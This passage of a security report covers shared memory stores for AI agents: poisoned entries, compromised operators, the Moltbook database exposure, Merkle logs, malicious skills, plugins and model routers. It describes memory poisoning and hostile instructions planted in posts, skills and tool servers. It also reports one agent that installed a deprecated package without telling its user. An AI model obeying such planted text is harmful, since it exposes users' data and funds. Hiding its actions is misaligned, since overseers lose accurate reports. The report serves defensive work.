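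An accusation should therefore trigger a reversible withdrawal, not permanent deletion. The company could require a person to approve any large deletion and, in a store with many members, send disputed entries to a panel like PerMIT's.

### Withdrawing, rebuilding and labelling

Zhao and colleagues first withdraw all affected entries, then rebuild what they can from the remaining sources and return only the entries that pass validation. In the example, the company could rebuild B from its eleven honest tips. C could return without its advice on timeouts until someone tries a repeated request on the payment company's test system. The reviewer shouldn't look for the answer in the store, since B and C would appear to confirm A. Members endorsed the old text of C, so the new version needs new endorsements.

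Rebuilding doesn't always work. After deletions, Zhao and colleagues restored 22.4% of candidate entries on ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use software tools, and 5.1% on MemoryArena, which has long tasks over several sessions. Trying every possible repair raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%.

Ameur and colleagues had much better results. Deleting 1% of messages cut their question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8, and re-summarising the surviving messages restored it to 27.9. Their system still had the original messages, whereas many MemoryArena entries could not be rebuilt without the deleted source. A store should therefore keep the entries behind its summaries so that it can rebuild the summaries after a deletion.

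Another option is to keep suspicious entries but label them. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) uses signed, reversible labels, so a later decision can clear an entry without erasing the record of the earlier suspicion. In a test with 100 targeted questions, planted text reached the top five results for 94 questions without the labels and for none with them. Only 4 of 18,808 clean memories ended up wrongly labelled.

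However, the detector looked for several entries from the same session sharing an unusual opening, a pattern typical of this attack. A single plausible lie like A would probably escape it. A label also helps only if it changes what the store returns or if it reaches the agent with the text. Graphiti returned revoked policies despite their marks, and the agents never saw the marks.

The choice should depend on why the contractor was removed. If the contractor's job simply ended, the company can keep the entries and assign them to a current employee, who will be responsible for corrections. If the contractor was dishonest, the company should withdraw everything derived from their work and start the review with entries that affect payments or other risky actions. It should permanently delete only confidential text and entries that reviewers have confirmed to be malicious.

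Restoring a backup from before the clean-up can undo all of this. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored store to apply every deletion and access change made since the backup. The company has to keep a list of those changes where restoring the backup won't overwrite it.

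## A compromised store operator

An operator can deliberately restore an old backup to bring back a withdrawn entry or a revoked member's access. Most of the defences described so far wouldn't stop this, because they run on the operator's servers. Those servers check tokens, filter entries by permission, count votes and record where entries came from, and whoever controls them can change the results. Even MemLineage, which signs its entries, relies on an honest host.

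### Operators that look and operators that interfere

A compromised operator may only read members' entries and queries while returning everything correctly, or it may interfere by changing what members receive. Encryption can protect members from reading by the operator, but they can't detect it because copying data leaves no trace on their side. They can detect most interference if they keep evidence of what the store contained. CryptPad's threat model covers servers that read data, while CS 161's datastore adversary also interferes.

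Few operators are corrupt, but many people can reach a server's data. *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, a talk by Mazières on untrusted file servers, lists system administrators, contractors and hosting company staff among those with access they don't need. Mazières also points out that people expect a broken server to stop working, after which they restore a backup. A backup doesn't help against tampering that nobody has noticed.

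An intruder with administrator rights can do whatever a corrupt administrator can, and a configuration error may give similar powers to someone who happens to find it. All three belong in the same attacker class.

### Moltbook's missing database rule

In January 2026, a configuration error gave anyone on the internet most of an operator's powers over Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz, the security company that reported the error, describes it in *Hacking Moltbook*. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

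The site kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service, and sent each visitor's browser a Supabase key as part of the page. This is normal, because the key only identifies the project, and row-level security rules determine which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could access the whole database without logging in. Wiz found the key within minutes of starting to browse the site.

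The database held API tokens for 1.5 million agents, and anyone with a token could post and send messages as that agent. Only about 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each, so a vote among Moltbook's agents would have been easy to rig. The database also held 4,060 private conversations in plain text. In some, agents had shared OpenAI API keys, so the leak exposed accounts at an unrelated company. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) adds that private messages give an impostor the familiar tone and shared context needed for convincing fraud.

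Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook had closed the tables containing tokens and owners by 23:29, and those containing private messages and votes by 00:13. But anyone could still edit posts, which Wiz proved by changing the title and text of a live one. Moltbook blocked these edits at 00:44, 75 minutes after the first fix. Wiz then found more exposed tables, one with 29,631 email addresses, and Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00.

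On a site for agents, leaving posts open to editing may have been more dangerous than leaking personal data, since an attacker could have put hostile instructions into a popular post that thousands of agents were reading.

An operator that controls its servers completely has six abilities. Moltbook's open database gave strangers most of them:

| Ability | What the attacker can do | Did Moltbook's database allow it? |
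|---|---|---|
| Read | See members' entries, messages and queries | Yes, including private messages |
| Alter | Change an existing entry | Yes, Wiz edited a live post |
| Impersonate | Publish in a member's name | Yes, with any of the exposed tokens |
| Withhold | Keep an entry from people who should get it | In effect, by overwriting the post |
| Roll back | Return an old version as if it were current | One post at a time, using a saved copy of the old text |
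| Show a split view | Give different members different versions | Not through the database alone, since everyone read the same records |

To present a split view, the attacker must also control the program that answers members' requests. Someone who takes over the whole server controls that program too.

Wiz notes that the exposure raises doubts about every post, vote and reputation score from that period. An investigator couldn't settle those doubts from Moltbook's own database, because an intruder could have changed its records. Closing the database also didn't cancel tokens that someone had already copied, so a store in this position has to replace every token.

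### Encrypting and signing entries

Members can stop the operator from reading entries by encrypting them on their own machines with a key that the operator never receives. Encrypting the server's disks isn't enough, because a running server has to decrypt them. Even with encrypted entries, the operator can see who publishes, who reads and when. For example, if one company's agents suddenly read dozens of entries at three in the morning, the operator can infer that something there has probably broken.

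The operator can also keep the encrypted entries until someone finds a way to break the encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a December statement by US security agencies that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the National Security Agency warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. For entries that must stay secret for many years, a store should use post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and should be able to replace the algorithm if researchers find a weakness.

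Signatures let readers detect altered entries, provided that readers get the public keys from someone other than the operator.

The signature should cover everything that affects how agents use the entry, including its identifier, version number and tags. If it covers only the text, the operator can tag honest advice about a test system as advice about live payments. Confidence scores need the same protection, because in a store like cq the operator could set a false entry's confidence to 1. Readers can avoid this by themselves counting signed endorsements that each name one exact version of the entry.

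Unlike tokens, signatures also prevent impersonation. An agent sends its token to the server with each request, so an operator that controls the login program can copy the token and use it. To check a signature, the server needs only the public key, which can't produce new signatures.

In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) tested a simpler scheme in which the server uses a secret key to calculate a tag for each new entry and ignores any entry without a valid tag. The tests used 15 company knowledge bases and attackers who wrote directly to the database, for example through a configuration error. The scheme reduced the attackers' success rate from 93–100% to 0%.

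At Moltbook, Sharma's scheme would have caught edits made directly in the database, but not posts made with stolen tokens, because the server would have tagged those as genuine. It offers no protection against a compromised operator, because the server holds the key that both creates and checks the tags. Replacing the key after a break-in would also invalidate every earlier entry. The scheme therefore suits a company that trusts its server but worries about its database. If members don't trust the server, they have to sign entries themselves.

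### A log of eight entries

A valid signature doesn't show that an entry is current or that no other entries are missing. To detect rollbacks and omissions, members need a way to check the whole list of entries without downloading it each time.

An append-only Merkle log makes this possible. Websites' security certificates already depend on such logs, and Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, applies them to records of what AI agents do. The log combines the hashes of all the entries in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries, it looks like this:

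```
                    root
               /            \
          h1-4                h5-8
         /    \              /    \
      h1-2    h3-4        h5-6    h7-8
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
    h1   h2  h3  h4     h5   h6  h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h3-4 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on. The operator signs the root and the number of entries, which together form the log head. If anyone changes one character of entry 3, then h3, h3-4, h1-4 and the root all change.

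An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose Dana's agent has the log head and receives entry 3. The operator also sends it three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The agent then does the following:

1. It calculates h3 from the text of the entry.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h3-4.
3. It combines h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4.
4. It combines h1-4 with h5-8 and compares the result with the root in the log head.

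If they match, the entry is in the log exactly as Dana's agent received it. The proof grows slowly, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. At 10,000 entries Zhang's proofs took 448 bytes, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose Dana's agent saved the log head when there were six entries. Its root was the hash of h1-4 and h5-6. The operator now sends h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The agent combines h1-4 with h5-6 and checks that the result is the old root. It then combines h5-6 with h7-8 to get h5-8, combines h1-4 with that, and checks that the result is the new root. If both match, nobody has changed or removed the first six entries.

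Consistency proofs catch a rollback if the agent remembers the last head it saw. If the operator presents a six-entry log to an agent that has a head for eight entries, the agent can detect that two are missing. An agent that starts each session with no memory has the same problem as the CS 161 program, so it needs to keep the latest head on its member's machine. A new member can get the head from a colleague.

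An honest operator that restores a backup after a crash will fail the same check. The people responsible for the store should then sign an announcement that lists what is missing from the backup, so that members can decide whether to continue from that backup.

Withholding is harder to deal with. After publishing an entry, the writer's agent should ask for an inclusion proof, in case the operator accepted the entry but never added it to the log. Readers, however, can't use the log to check that a search returned the right entries. If agents read only the top five results, the operator can keep a correction in the log but rank it twentieth. To catch this, someone has to run the search independently over the full list of entries.

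If the operator refuses to answer at all, no proof will recover the data. Members need copies with another company or on their own machines.

### Why members must compare log heads

The operator can still build two logs. Suppose entry 7 withdraws the contractor's bad advice about refunds. The operator shows Alice the real log, but shows Dana one with the same first six entries and a harmless tip in place of entry 7. Dana's inclusion and consistency proofs all verify, because the operator has computed a separate tree for her, and her agent keeps refunding customers twice.

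Alice and Dana can discover this by comparing their log heads. They have to do this through a channel the operator doesn't control, such as the company's chat system. If both heads cover eight entries but have different roots, the operator has shown them different logs. If one log is longer, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two heads, which it can't provide. Because the operator signed both heads, Alice and Dana can also prove to outsiders what it did.

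The theory behind this came from research on file servers. In *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, Mazières and Shasha (2002) explain that users cannot notice at once whenever a server misbehaves, and propose a weaker guarantee called fork consistency. If the server hides even one change by one user from another, those two users will never see each other's changes again. They can then easily detect the problem by communicating directly.

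They designed SUNDR, a file system that provides this guarantee even if the server does not follow the protocol. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) describes a working version comparable in speed to NFS, a standard network file system.

A shared store can get a similar effect if every writer includes the latest log head they have seen in each signed entry. Suppose Alice has seen the real entry 7 and then publishes entry 9, which contains a head that doesn't fit Dana's log. Dana's agent will notice the conflict if it receives entry 9, so the operator has to hide everything Alice writes from then on to avoid discovery. Without these heads, the operator could hide the one correction and pass on the rest of Alice's work, and Dana would have little reason to suspect anything.

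People may notice when a colleague goes silent, but agents probably won't unless a developer tells them to check. In the simplest arrangement, every agent posts its current log head to a separate channel once a day, and a small program raises an alarm if two heads conflict.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much each layer of such a log contributes. They recorded 10,000 simulated agent actions and tampered with the record at ten positions:

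| Protection | Edits found | Deletions found | Forks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each record includes the hash of the previous one | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Merkle trees added | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Roots also published on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last record, because no later record contained its hash. The researchers detected forks only when they compared them with roots stored elsewhere. These results follow from the design, so they don't show whether people would make the comparison.

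A Merkle tree alone also gives less protection against an operator than the table indicates. Zhang's system doesn't protect against someone with full control of the machine, who could stop the program, edit the stored entries and build a new tree. The log head helps against such an operator only if someone else already has a copy of it.

A blockchain is one place to keep that copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing a root after every 100 records would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 records on one of the cheaper networks. At one record per second, the operator could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of records. Publishing after every ten records would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the cost to about $23. A blockchain makes sense for organisations that can't agree on anyone to keep the roots. Members of one company can use their chat system instead.

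Members who discover a fork know that the operator misbehaved, but they still have to repair the store. The entries in both versions still have valid member signatures, so members can combine them and move them to another operator. They also have to find out what their agents did while entries were missing.

### Search can reveal encrypted entries

Encrypting entries makes it difficult for the server to search them. A server that compares tags, as cq does, needs to read the tags, which reveal what each entry is about. A server that compares meanings needs embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Encrypting the text but giving the operator its embeddings can still expose the text, because an attacker can often turn an embedding back into text. Sharma notes that OWASP includes this attack, called embedding inversion, in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications.

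The best-known demonstration is *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), by John Morris and colleagues at Cornell. Their program guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding, and repeatedly corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, as well as patients' full names from the embeddings of clinical notes. In English, 32 tokens is about 24 words, enough for a sentence containing a password or the address of an internal server. Longer texts are harder to recover word for word.

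That attack needs access to the model that produced the embeddings, which an operator running the search service would normally have. In 2025, another Cornell team showed that this access isn't always necessary. They translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without any matching pairs of texts to learn from, and could then extract sensitive information about the original documents. Keeping the embedding model's name secret is therefore a poor defence, and a team should treat embeddings as confidentially as the text.

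Queries need protection too. Even if all the entries are public, a company's agents may reveal an unannounced product or a security problem through their searches.

### Searching on the member's machine

Members can avoid this conflict by downloading the encrypted entries, decrypting them and searching them locally. The operator then doesn't need to see text, embeddings or queries. It also can't hide a correction by ranking it low, and members can check that their copy is complete by comparing it with the log head.

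This is practical for a fairly large store. Suppose a store has 100,000 entries of 2,000 characters each, and each entry's embedding has 1,024 four-byte numbers. The text is about 200 MB and the embeddings are about 410 MB. If members edit 200 entries a day, each machine downloads about 1.2 MB of updates daily. A laptop can compare a query with 100,000 embeddings in well under a second.

Local search protects members from the operator, but its main drawback is that every member's machine holds everything that member may read. A thief who steals an unlocked laptop can take all of it at once, and so can a member who misuses their own access, such as a contractor who is about to leave. Limits on the number of entries per query no longer work, because the operator doesn't see the queries.

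It is also awkward for agents that run for only a few minutes on a temporary cloud machine, since they would have to download the store each time. A company could run one search server for all its agents and give it the decryption key. That server would also be a store operator, able to read entries, but the company would control it.

### Confidential hardware and Omega

Alternatively, the operator's server can do the search inside confidential hardware. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, so that the administrators of the physical server can't read it. Before a member's agent sends any keys, it asks for an attestation, a report signed by the hardware that contains hashes of the software running in the virtual machine. The agent continues only if these match the hashes of the version it expects.

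*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that uses this approach to run agents on untrusted cloud servers. Omega combines AMD's confidential processors with NVIDIA's confidential graphics chips, so the language model's computation is also protected. The researchers assume that an attacker controls the cloud provider's operating system, network, storage and scheduling, and can replay old messages or forge new ones.

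Omega saves agents' long-term memory in an encrypted log that several agents can share. When an agent adds an entry, the protected software attaches the next number from a trusted counter that can only go up. It then encrypts the entry in a way that makes any later change detectable, before sending it to the cloud provider's disk. When an agent reads the log, the software decrypts the entries and checks their numbers.

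Suppose the counter has reached eight and the operator restores a disk from the day before, when there were only six entries. The six old entries decrypt correctly, but their numbers don't match the counter, so Omega detects the rollback. With the counter, agents don't have to remember a log head. The check only works if the operator can't reset the counter along with the disk.

Omega ran as fast as ordinary deployments in the researchers' tests. A store could use the same design to search plain text inside the protected machine, without sending every entry to every member. The store could then enforce limits on reading, which it can't do when members search locally.

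But attestation shows only which software is running. If the approved software has a flaw, an attacker can exploit it inside the protected machine, and Omega doesn't defend against components that become malicious after passing their checks. It also doesn't protect against denial of service, side channels or physical attacks on the hardware.

The exclusion of physical attacks now matters more. In autumn 2025, a team led by researchers at KU Leuven published Battering RAM, an attack that uses a $50 circuit board plugged in between the processor and its memory. The board behaves normally while the computer starts and passes its checks, then secretly redirects memory addresses to give the attacker access to protected data. The attack broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology that Omega uses, on servers with DDR4 memory.

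TEE.fail, published soon afterwards by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere, works on newer servers with DDR5 memory and needs equipment costing less than $1,000. It records the encrypted data travelling to and from memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so repeated patterns reveal what the processor is doing. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including Intel attestation keys. With an attestation key, an attacker can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also used forged reports to undermine NVIDIA's protection for graphics chips.

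Confidential hardware is still useful against remote attackers and administrators who never enter the data centre, because they can't plug a circuit board into the server. It is a much weaker defence against a hosting company's technicians or a government that can seize the machine. Members worried about those attackers should search locally. Members who rely on confidential hardware should still compare log heads, because the comparison would reveal a rollback or split view even if someone had broken the hardware's protection.

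### How much a server break-in costs

The Moltbook break-in took a few minutes and required no special skill. Recent evidence on better-protected servers comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models in simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

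By December, two OpenAI models had passed a much harder test, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network had stronger security controls, and its designers hadn't planted a way in. The models had to gain administrator control over the Windows systems in the fictional company's research department. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

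Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra runs. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

These figures cover only the computing costs of an attack under particular conditions:

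| Condition in the test | What it means for a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking | The attacker has to get around the safeguards or find another capable model |
| A router error let the models reach internal services from the start, though without a login | The attacker first has to get inside, which may cost more |
| Automated protection was running, but no security team was responding | A team that notices the attack may stop it |
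| One Windows protection for passwords was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | A fully updated network may be harder to break into |
| The models worked without human help | A skilled person guiding the model might do better |
| The network was small and had no cloud services | Attacks on a store hosted in the cloud may need different methods |

Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

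The disabled safeguards and the head start are the main reasons to think a real attack would cost more. Even so, if only one attempt in ten worked against small companies that run shared stores, at $168 per attempt, each successful break-in would cost about $1,700 in computing. An ordinary criminal could afford that, and one break-in could reach every member whose agents use the store.

Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, keep systems off the internet unless they need it, and practise isolating and restoring compromised machines. Operators should do all of this, but a store's members usually can't check whether they have. Members can sign their own entries and compare log heads whatever the operator does, and this takes very little computation. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system typically took about 48 microseconds per record, and each record took up 512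 bytes.

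## Compromised identity services, software and model providers

Members who sign and encrypt their own entries don't have to trust the store operator with the contents. They depend instead on the service that matches keys to members, the people who sign the store's rules, the software that handles an entry before encryption, and the company whose model processes it after decryption.

### False keys and ghost members

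Suppose Alice wants to share an entry only with Dana. Her agent asks the key directory for Dana's public key, but the directory is compromised and returns the attacker's key instead. The attacker intercepts the entry, decrypts it, re-encrypts it with Dana's real key and passes it on, so neither Alice nor Dana notices. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), a draft for the internet's standards body, points out that this attack is very easy for an operator that both distributes the keys and delivers the messages.

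In an encrypted group, the attacker can add a member instead of swapping a key. MLS, the group messaging standard, relies on an authentication service to confirm who owns each key. Beurdouche and colleagues warn that a compromised service could certify the attacker's key as belonging to another of Dana's devices. This "ghost user" also keeps its access when the group changes keys after removing a member, because the group sends the new key to everyone still on its list.

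The sign of either attack is a key that its supposed owner never registered. Beurdouche and colleagues recommend showing users every change in membership, but users can easily overlook a change in a large group. Changes are even easier to miss when the members are agents, because one person may own dozens of them and would hardly notice another.

Key transparency detects false keys but doesn't prevent them. The directory has to keep all public keys in an append-only Merkle log, so that Dana sees the same keys under her name as her colleagues do. A program on her machine regularly looks up her name and raises an alarm if it finds a key she didn't add. If the program checks once a day, the attacker may have up to a day to read entries. The attacker could also remove the key before the check, so if the log has no outside auditor, anyone who looks up a very new key has to check later that it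 is still there.

The directory can also show Dana a clean log and Alice a false one. An outside auditor can catch this, unless the two collude. Members can also catch it by querying the log anonymously, so that the directory doesn't know which version to show them, or by comparing log heads with each other. Comparing heads fails if the directory can divide members into groups that never talk to each other. The detailed specification, *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), was still a draft in November 2026.

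A small team can compare keys in person, for example by scanning a QR code. That is impractical for hundreds of agents that each run for a few minutes, but colleagues could verify one key per owner in person, and the owner could use that key to sign each agent's key. The directory then couldn't list a fake agent as that owner's.

### People who sign the rules

A store also has policies, for example on who may export customer records or which entries need review. If agents obey any policy with a valid signature, whoever holds the signing key can change what all of them may do.

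*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes AAM/5C, a reference model for companies whose agents run parts of their computer systems. Each action needs an authorisation based on a signed policy, and a separate checkpoint verifies the authorisation before the action goes ahead. Goujon lists nine threats and finds no strong countermeasure for two of them, a compromised model provider and a co-signing insider who uses a legitimately held key to sign a harmful policy. The checkpoint can't distinguish this policy from a good one because the signature is genuine.

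Dividing the insider's power is a partial defence. Two people must sign any change that gives agents more freedom, while one person can restrict them immediately. Someone else holds the key that seals the logs, so the insider can't erase the evidence. Somebody also has to read policy changes and look for any that widen access without a clear reason.

This fails if the two signers collude or if an attacker steals both keys. Goujon doesn't specify how to keep the keys safe, and accepts that none of the model's guarantees hold if that protection fails. The model is also entirely conceptual. It rates countermeasures by expert judgement, and nobody has measured how well they work.

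Honest signers can also approve a harmful change by mistake. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied a system in which agents draft data-sharing policies and people approve them. They made 90 edits to an agreement and tested each on 344,512 requests. Six edits changed only the classification of a field. For example, if a policy lets agents export anything that isn't confidential, relabelling salaries as ordinary data lets agents export them, even though the policy's text stays the same. All six edits changed what the system allowed, but they passed an automated comparison of the old and new policies.

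Two people who rely on the same comparison would probably both miss such a change. Treating a new label as a new policy would send all six edits to a reviewer, but the registry this needs doesn't exist yet. Reviewers' time is also limited. Lee and Lee estimate that a central team would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, and requiring two approvals would roughly double the number of approvers needed.

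### PCM and its signing service

When one agent tells another that a person approved a refund, the receiver usually has no evidence beyond the sender's claim. A signature from the sender doesn't help, because a hijacked agent can sign a false claim. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol that requires no trust in the sending agent. A separate signing service holds all the keys and records the agent's tool calls and people's approvals in a log that the agent can't write to.

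The agent attaches the relevant records to its message. The receiver checks them and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim supported only by the agent's own report stays unproven.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. PCM accepted 10 of these, while checking only the message signature accepted 643. All 10 relied on outdated evidence, such as a record of tests that had passed before a change to the code made them fail. PCM also rejected 2 of the 83 honest messages.

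These results assume an honest signing service. The same key signs messages, permissions and log heads, so anyone who steals it can forge all three. Outside witnesses can countersign the log heads, which makes a false history easier to expose, but nobody countersigns the messages or permissions. After a leak, receivers have to stop accepting the key and treat everything they have accepted since the leak as unverified. Ghosh postpones a separate key for messages and permissions until a later version.

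The current software records every message it signs, so a signed message missing from the service's records would be one sign of a stolen key. But an attacker who controlled the whole service could add the missing record.

### Plugins, tool servers and skills

A store's client plugin handles each entry before encryption and after decryption, often with all of the developer's permissions. An attacker who controls the plugin can read the store without breaking any encryption.

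In 2026, an attacker got malware into MemOS, an open-source memory system for AI agents with about 11,500 stars on GitHub. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* relays the findings of the security company Socket. The attacker published three malicious versions of the MemOS plugin for OpenClaw and one of the MemOS Python package. In the plugin, the malware ran when OpenClaw's gateway started and whenever a user's prompt triggered a memory recall. It looked for credentials for GitHub, Amazon's cloud, Slack, Stripe and other services. The plugin also exposed users' prompts to the attacker.

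The malicious plugin releases came from an account that had published genuine ones, so checking the publisher's name wouldn't have helped. But the releases lacked the usual reference to their exact source code, which Socket took as a sign that someone had hijacked the account. It advised users to go back to the last safe versions and replace every secret the malware could have reached, including any in their prompts.

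Pinning and reproducible builds would probably have helped. Pinning means a machine installs only one exact version of a program, ideally identified by its hash. A team that had pinned version 0.1.20 of the plugin wouldn't have received the malicious 0.1.21. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the same file as the official release. If an attacker has changed only the release, the two files won't match. Neither defence helps if the harmful code is in the source and reviewers miss it.

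Pinning also fails when the pinned file links to instructions hosted elsewhere. A skill is a text file that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a harmless-looking skill that linked to an outside page. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) recounts that the skill passed every check before AIR replaced the linked content. The skill file didn't have to change, so its hash would still have matched. According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), the scanners included Cisco's and NVIDIA's, and AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. Reviewers should therefore require a skill to contain all its instructions.

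Tool servers that run on the publisher's machines are even harder to check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports figures from the security company Ox Security on MCP servers, which provide tools to agents. Ox found that 67% ran on the publisher's infrastructure, where users can't verify the code. It also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it saw, though this figure probably counts only servers Ox had flagged. Users of those malicious servers had no safe version to pin.

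An old version can be dangerous too. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs on sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. One of these servers has a flaw that lets a prompt injection run any command on the developer's machine, and its maintainers won't fix it. In 98% of the sessions, the package's name apparently came from the agent's training. One agent looked up a package, saw that it was deprecated and installed it without telling the user. Teams that pin versions therefore need a person to review updates, and agents shouldn't choose their own packages.

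Few public skills appear to be malicious, but some reach many users. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of them, and the registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. Similarly, *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that most of 703 malicious skills from the ClawHub registry came from a few large campaigns. But one family of malicious skills had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The attackers had copied existing skills and added the harmful code later, which pinning does help against.

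Automated scans are not enough to catch all malware. In November 2026, researchers counted 487 public repositories containing malware from another campaign. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that one infected skill was still in a public directory after passing three scans.

### The model provider and the companies in between

An agent must decrypt an entry before a model can read it. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider sees the entry, the user's request and any secrets in either. The provider also returns the agent's next action, so a compromised provider could change the account number in a payment or add a line to a command.

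Attackers may compromise the model provider itself. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that a self-spreading attack on software packages in 2026 compromised two OpenAI employees' devices. The attackers stole a limited amount of credential material, and OpenAI replaced certificates as a precaution.

Some agents reach their model through a router, a service that passes requests on to several providers. A router has the same two powers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a harmless answer from the provider may be harmful by the time it reaches the agent.

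In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine of them inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen touched cloud credentials the researchers had planted, and one stole cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. Most of the routers tested were free services of uncertain origin, so the rates don't apply to established companies.

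Two routers in the study misbehaved only under certain conditions, which makes tampering hard to find by testing. If a router altered one request in 1,000 at random, 100 test requests would miss it about 90% of the time. A router that reacts only to a certain word would pass every test that didn't include that word.

A company can avoid routers by connecting to the provider directly. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called AEGIS, in which a small program inside confidential hardware relays the text. The user's machine sends nothing until attestation succeeds. In the paper's tests, AEGIS blocked all four types of router attack and added about six milliseconds per request.

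Someone still has to check that the program is safe, but its trusted part is only 851 lines long. When Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of its security rules, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The researchers assume that the model provider is honest, so AEGIS doesn't protect against a dishonest one.

To detect a compromised provider, Goujon suggests recording the model's hash and version at the start of each session (attestation) and regularly asking the model a fixed set of test questions. A changed hash or unusual answers would be a warning sign. But a matching hash doesn't show that the original model was safe, and a model could behave badly only on requests that the test questions don't cover. If the hash comes only from the provider, a dishonest provider can report the expected one.

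Another defence is to have a model from a different provider check risky actions. If the first model proposes a refund to a new bank account, the second receives the customer's request and the company's refund policy and checks whether they justify the payment. A compromised provider would then also need the second model to approve the payment.

This seems worthwhile for payments and permission changes, but the case for it rests on argument rather than measurement. The two models could make the same mistake, especially if both read from the same store, as the agents in Shen and colleagues' tests did. A router that handled both requests could also tamper with both answers.

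A second model can't stop the first provider from copying the text it reads, and it gives a second provider access to that text. Members also can't detect the copying. For the most confidential entries, the company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but it then depends on whoever made and distributed the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a report of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it.

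### Naming the trusted party

Every design requires trusting someone who could cause harm. PCM requires trust in the signing service, though not in the agent. AEGIS removes the need to trust the router's operator, but users still have to trust the model provider and the maker of the confidential-computing hardware. Even a company that runs everything itself relies on its administrators and on software written by others.

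A threat model should therefore list each trusted party, what it could do if compromised and who would notice. Each entry should be specific enough to check, unlike "We trust our suppliers". For example, an entry could record that the company trusts a particular model provider not to alter payments, that a compromised provider could redirect refunds, and that the finance team compares refunds with customers' requests every evening. The timing of that check also shows how long the company could lose money before anyone found out.

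## Matching defences to attackers

A defence that works against one attacker can be useless against another. The table below shows how well twelve defences work against the main attacks of each attacker class. "Stops" means the attack fails as long as the defence's assumptions hold. "Limits" means the attack becomes rarer, smaller or easier to detect, and a dash means the defence has no effect. These ratings apply to attackers acting alone. Hardware isolation means running the store in confidential hardware, and a clean copy is a backup from before the attack.

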